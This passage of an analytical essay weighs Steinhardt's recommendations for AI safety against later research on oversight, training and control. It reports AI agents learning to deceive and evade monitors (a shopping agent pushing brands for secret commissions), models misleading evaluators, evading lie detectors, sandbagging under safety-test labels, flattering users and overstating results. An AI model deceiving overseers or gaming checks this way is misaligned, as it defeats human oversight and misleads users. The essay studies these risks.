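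The side effects are not wholly unpredictable either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varies a good deal from question to question. They could partly predict this pattern from the model's internal activity on those questions before the narrow fine-tuning.

### Does emergence make control harder?

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) draw a lesson from emergence that is almost the opposite of Steinhardt's. All three are at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. In their view, a system shows emergence when a few large-scale variables are enough to describe and predict it, so people can ignore the details. Engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics, and economists can forecast recessions, imperfectly, without following every shopper. Emergence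 in this sense makes a system easier to describe, predict and control.

Krakauer and colleagues also doubt much of the evidence for emergence in language models. In one well-known case, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on three-digit addition, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Such jumps can depend on how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has three digits and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will get 12.5% of whole answers right. If it improves to 90% on each digit, it will get 73% right. Krakauer and colleagues would not count even a genuine jump as emergence without evidence that the network had reorganized itself internally in a way that permits a simpler description. Training adjusts every part of a network to fit an enormous body of text, so it may simply have programmed the ability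 in.

The toxic persona comes close to the kind of useful large-scale property sought in the Alignment Forum post, although the post doesn't discuss it. It is a single variable that shifts behaviour across many subjects. Its average rise, sometimes measured on just one question, was enough to separate the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The guess in the post was that averages and other simple linear measures would be unlikely to reveal such properties, but in this case an average did. So the difficulty Steinhardt describes may be temporary for some behaviours, which look irreducible until somebody finds the right variable and then become easier to manage.

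The LessWrong commenter hoped that research into networks' inner workings could supply the missing modularity by letting people identify parts with known purposes, test them in isolation and edit them. The commenter conceded that this needed far better tools than existed and would not be enough alone. Features are not modules of that kind, because pushing one hard evidently disturbs other abilities. Wang and colleagues had to limit how hard they pushed each feature to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%. They suggest using features as an early warning instead, since the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed misalignment before their test questions did.

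### Is complexity science any help?

Even if Steinhardt is right about neural networks, he may have gained little from complex systems theory. *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)* (Ammann, 2023) is a dialogue between Ammann and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka considered complex-systems thinking "usually a trap". More than once he had spent a long time on papers from the field and concluded that they had no real content. He also doubted that its researchers share a method for settling disagreements, as mathematicians do with proofs.

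Ammann agreed that some of the work is hollow, but replied that the better work shares methods from physics, network science and the study of dynamical systems, and gains by applying them to many subjects. She also thinks it better handles the interaction between an agent and its environment. Researchers who hold the environment fixed to study a system's insides can wrongly conclude that all the causes lie inside.

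Commenters on the dialogue disagreed about what complexity science studies. One quoted David Krakauer, who limits it to systems that internally encode the world they live in, which excludes hurricanes. Another described good complexity science as basically the physicist's way of thinking, applied to complex systems. A language model with fixed weights would probably meet Krakauer's definition because it holds so much information about the world, but that has no direct bearing on whether it resists correction.

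Habryka's complaint applies to Steinhardt's essay, which uses vocabulary and examples from complexity science but none of its mathematics. Ammann's point about environments helps Steinhardt, because his better answer to the objection about neurons concerns the model's environment.

### A deployed model and its users

The people and firms around a deployed model do adapt. Steinhardt mentions users who look for prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. He also imagines a writing assistant that makes one style easier than others, so that style takes over and feeds back into the training data. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Noam Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen likewise apply the label "complex system" to AI together with its training and its surroundings. One of their examples is software whose house-price forecasts influence what people pay, which then influences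 the next forecasts. Another is workers paid to label training data who hand the work to an AI.

The argument over jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, shows why it matters which system one means. Belrose and Pope don't count jailbreaks as evidence that AI is hard to control, since a jailbreak is a way of controlling a model. The researcher Sam Marks objected, also under Byrnes's post, that a developer who wants a model never to say racist things has failed if a little pressure from a user makes it say them. Both have a point, since the model is easy to steer and the developer therefore can't count on how it will behave among millions of users.

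OpenAI had a different kind of failure after it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model had begun to flatter them and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. By its own account, it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update's changes together had weakened the reward that limited flattery. Results from the usual tests and from a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among its launch checks and released the update.

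People tend to reward agreement, and training strengthened what they rewarded, so the episode can be explained without a hidden agent in the network. OpenAI could correct the mistake within days because it still had the previous version, as Belrose and Pope would predict. Users' attachment to GPT-4o was harder to reverse. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 that August, so many users objected that the company soon restored the old model for paying customers.

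Changes to the training data may be even harder to undo. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* cites studies suggesting that AI-generated material makes up a growing share of the web, and notes that developers still struggle to detect this material and exclude it from training. A model's errors can therefore pass into later models even after its developer withdraws it.

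## How well do its six recommendations for AI hold up?

### Start with strong oversight

Steinhardt warns against training a model under error-prone human evaluators first and bringing in better ones later. The model could learn to fool the early evaluators, then refine its deception a little each time the oversight improved. If the oversight is good from the start, any deception that works would have to be very different from what the model already does, so training might never find it.

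The invented scores from his February 2023 post (6 for a good honest answer, 6.5 for undetected deception, 1 for detected deception) can illustrate this. If the early evaluators miss a trick 95% of the time, it earns 6.2 on average, more than an honest answer, so training reinforces it. Better evaluators might miss it only 85% of the time, which lowers its average to 5.7. But a slightly subtler version that they miss 93% of the time still earns 6.1. If the first evaluators instead miss a beginner's tricks only 20% of the time, deception earns 2.1, and slightly better deception would still earn less than honesty.

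Steinhardt's analogy is with antibiotics. A low dose lets some bacteria survive and evolve resistance, so doctors should give enough to kill them all by a wide margin. Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, argue that evolutionary theory doesn't support this as a general rule. A high dose leaves fewer bacteria to mutate, but it also kills the susceptible bacteria that compete with any resistant ones. Suppose that at a low dose, resistant mutants arise in 40% of patients and take over in 5% of those cases. Then 2% of patients end up with a resistant infection. A high dose might cut the 40% to 10%, but if the mutants then take over in half of those cases, resistant infections rise to 5% of patients.

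The risk of resistance is highest at intermediate doses, so the best choice is either the highest dose a patient can tolerate or the lowest that works. Aggressive treatment is right when the drugs suppress even the resistant strains, as combination therapy does with HIV. Czuppon, Day and colleagues (2023), in *A stochastic analysis of the interplay between antibiotic dose, mode of action*, also modelled the random births and deaths of individual cells, and found that how the bacteria compete and how the drug works affect whether resistant cells survive. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, calculated that containing an infection instead of trying to eliminate it sometimes more than doubles the time before treatment fails.

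So the medical rule is unreliable, but the advice about AI doesn't depend on it. High doses backfire because they kill the resistant strain's competitors. In training, deception competes with honest behaviour, which good oversight rewards. The danger of intermediate doses may carry over to AI, though, because mediocre oversight could remove the clumsy deception that people would notice and leave the subtle kind.

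*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) describes something like this. Under ordinary monitoring, AI agents in training were caught deceiving early on but later found more advanced ways past the monitor. One shopping agent recommended expensive brands to earn secret commissions and claimed they were higher quality. Once a single deceptive output got through, training reinforced it until it dominated the agent's behaviour. However, early deception is evidently not always permanent. In the same work, a method in which a verifier checks the monitor's claims turned deceptive agents into faithful ones during training, even with overseers weaker than the agents.

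The evidence on human judges is weaker. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which Steinhardt co-wrote, studied preference training, a form of fine-tuning on human ratings. After the models were trained this way, people with a few minutes to check each answer approved wrong ones more often, and the models had become hardly any more accurate.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious faults in the setup. In the task that asked questions about stories, the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model scored the answers without being given the stories. In the one setting they reran, with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward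 hacking disappeared. The reward hacking also disappeared with the newer model and shortened stories, but accuracy barely improved. They didn't repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead.

In a reply published with the LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team said that shortened inputs are common in practice and that withholding the stories simulated judges who had no time to read them. That is a fair reason to study very poor oversight, but the 2024 paper had presented its setup as standard practice. The paper's figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead.

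Later work tested better oversight directly. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to decide which answers needed careful review. Depending on the conditions, models learned either to be honest or to evade the detector. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) extended the method to models with up to 405 billion parameters. Their detector reads a model's internal activity and sends suspicious answers to a more reliable reviewer. When they set it to catch 99% of the deceptive answers in the training data, 34% of the smallest model's answers after training were deceptive and undetected, compared with 14% for the largest model.

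The trend is encouraging, but 14% is a lot for a detector that catches 99% of lies in the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that the detector works badly on unfamiliar material. A detector trained on a different dataset and set to catch 90% of lies wrongly flagged between 43% and 67% of honest answers from one family of models. Their defence against evasion includes a penalty on large changes in the model's behaviour. The penalty resembles Steinhardt's cliff, because it makes forms of deception that require such changes harder to reach.

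Strong oversight may be unavailable for hard tasks. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) imitated this situation by having small models, or people short of time, supervise larger models. The larger models learned from flawed demonstrations but still outperformed the small models that had written them. Preference training with unreliable judges then added little or nothing. If the penalty for changing the model was weak, the model exploited the judges' mistakes, and if it was strong, the model couldn't correct its own. Using the same judgments to replace bad demonstrations with better answers from the model, and then retraining it, worked better. Developers who have only weak judges can therefore still choose a safer way to use their feedback.

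The LessWrong commenter who became more pessimistic after reading the essay thought that no oversight is good enough once a model is far more capable than its overseers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives this some support. It estimates how often weaker AI systems would successfully oversee one that is 400 Elo points stronger, a lead with which a chess player should score about 91%. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game, but only 9.4% to 13.5% in three other games, including one about finding backdoors in code. Giving people more time to check may not help much. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

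Steinhardt's later answer is to build assistants that are better than people at oversight but not at everything. He argues that failures are often hard to find but easy to confirm, so developers can generate plenty of reliable training data. He cites an assistant built from an 8-billion-parameter model, which was better than the much larger GPT-4 at describing what activates particular neurons.

*Foundation Models for Oversight*, from Transluce, the research organisation he co-founded, proposes doing this at scale. The plan is to write about 100,000 programs, each an experiment on the model under study, and run each with about 10,000 different inputs. One program gives the model similar tasks with and without a label saying they are a safety test, and measures whether its work is worse with the label. The assistant would learn to predict which kinds of task produce that drop, and people could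 run the program to check its answer.

This partly answers the commenter, because an overseer can confirm some failures without matching the model's general ability. It doesn't help when people see deception but fail to recognise it, and the programs often rely on other AI models as judges. The plan also has no results yet. Steinhardt's advice to begin with the best available oversight is sound, but the later work gives less reason to think that doing so will prevent deception altogether, or that early mistakes can't be corrected.

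### Leave some systems unbuilt

Steinhardt points out that synthetic biologists treat some creations, such as engineered viruses, as too dangerous to make without strong justification and safeguards. He thought machine learning lacked such a culture. In a later example from biology, 38 scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Such bacteria might escape immune defences and natural predators. Nobody had made one, and some of the signatories had worked towards the technology themselves. The group recommended that mirror bacteria not be created, and that funders not support the work, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

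The main AI commitments, by contrast, concern how companies build AI and leave open whether they should build a particular system at all. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The closest equivalent to the biologists' warning is the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at nearly everything until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it, but the companies building the strongest models have carried on.

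Mirror bacteria were an easier case than AI. They are simple to define, and scientists can get many of the expected benefits from mirror-image molecules without making a living cell. A dangerous AI system may differ from a useful one only in degree, and the useful one can be very profitable. Steinhardt was right that ruling out some AI systems deserves consideration, but he gives no test for deciding which ones.

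### Keep models diverse

Companies deploy many copies of the same model, or several models derived from one base. A flaw in the original model may then be present in all of them. Steinhardt hopes different models could check one another. If three monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three, but if they always miss the same attacks, 10% still do.

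Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one popular set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and makers differed. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

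Some agreement is unsurprising, because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models can also share factual mistakes without sharing unwanted goals, which worry Steinhardt most. Still, the figures make it unwise to assume that a second model is an independent check.

Steinhardt, citing Hendrycks, cautions that if AI systems with diverse goals compete, economic and selection pressures may favour the worst of them. This applies mainly to systems competing for money or users, so the recommendation is safest when applied to monitors. A company can vary the models that check its agents without deploying more competing agents.

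### Avoid positive feedback loops

Steinhardt worries especially about loops in which AI improves itself rapidly or its goals shift quickly. But some positive feedback loops level off. Suppose each improvement leads to another that is g times as large. If g is 0.5, the total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) never exceeds twice the first improvement. If g stays at 1.1, the total grows without limit.

Nobody has measured g for AI research as a whole, but the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) tested one part of the loop in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.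 The results suggest that AI was still poor at inventing training methods, but they don't rule out a strong loop, because AI also speeds up research by writing code and running experiments.

A slower loop could weaken oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that tired supervisors approve an agent's plans too quickly. If a company treats these approvals as evidence of success and trains on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that discourage careful checking. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how strong it is. OpenAI did accidentally train GPT-4o to flatter users through a similar use of ratings.

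"Avoid feedback loops" is too blunt a rule. Companies want AI to speed up their research and are unlikely to give that up altogether. It would be more realistic for them to measure how strong a loop is and agree in advance when to interrupt it. The approval loop is easier to weaken, because a company can choose not to train on hasty approvals.

### Grow large safe systems from small safe ones

Steinhardt wants developers to build in good behaviour from the beginning, including a willingness to shut down and a habit of reporting possible mistakes, because he doesn't expect fine-tuning to repair a pretrained model with unsafe goals. He also suggests waiting until fine-tuning to teach a model to use tools, because a model that learns early to act on the world may be more likely to acquire goals about it.

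His starting point is *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak and colleagues, 2023), which tested several ways of using feedback during pretraining. In the most successful, an automatic scorer rates each piece of text, and a marker before the text labels it good or bad. The model learns from both kinds, and developers later ask it to continue from the "good" marker. This cut undesirable output, such as offensive text, by up to a factor of ten and worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and avoiding offensive text is much simpler than accepting shutdown.

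Later experiments used larger models. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material about dangerous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge. Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents about AI behaving well, and misalignment in their tests fell from 45% to 9%. Adding documents about AI behaving badly increased misalignment. Later training weakened these differences but didn't remove them. The alignment result is better evidence for Steinhardt's view than the biology result because it concerns how a model behaves rather than what it knows.

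But later training can also have broad effects. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic trained older versions of its Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, which is quite different from giving advice. Training on stories about AI behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but didn't improve the results of separate audits.

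That last result is a reason not to judge safety training by a test that resembles it. Jack Lindsey wrote on behalf of an Anthropic research team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. So the success with ethical advice was apparently not typical.

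How far training carries over to other behaviour may also depend on the model. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found that such training shifted how often versions of Llama 3.1 changed their answers after pushback by between 19 and 37 points, but the shift was about 1 point or less in Qwen3 and Gemma 4. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes the disclosure of failures as unstable under reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for its results. Such disclosure is close to the self-reporting that Steinhardt wanted developers to build in early, so developers would need to keep testing for it after each later stage of training.

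Steinhardt was right that pretraining matters for safety and that its effects can last. He was too pessimistic about fine-tuning, which has sometimes changed behaviour well beyond the examples used in training and in one case easily suppressed emergent misalignment. Developers have good reason to work on both stages, since neither has proved reliable alone.

### Train models to have limited aims

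Financial rules limit how much a bank can stake on certain risks, so that one bad decision does less damage. Steinhardt proposes a similar limit for AI and credits the idea to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Developers would give a model many different goals and train it to stop pursuing each one after a certain point, in the hope that it would learn to limit its aims in general.

By October 2023 Steinhardt expected varied training to limit most drives anyway, much as thirst stops once a person has drunk enough. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models respect such limits, using simple simulations that ran for many steps. In some, the model had to keep a quantity near a target; in others, it had to balance several goals or avoid exhausting a renewable resource. The models often understood the task and did well at first, but later drifted into ignoring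 the target or maximising one goal at the expense of the rest. This counts against the view that limits will appear by default. But the simulations were artificial, and the models may have lost track of a long, repetitive task without having any unlimited drive. The models are also old now, and the experiment didn't try the training that he recommends.

Even a model that aims only for its set target might keep working after reaching it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI with the modest goal of making at least a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it may keep using resources to make sure. Developers would therefore have to limit the effort and resources a model uses as well as the amount it tries to achieve. The idea is easy enough to be worth trying, but it works only if what a model learns from many small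 tasks carries over to new and larger ones, and alignment training often fails to carry over that way.
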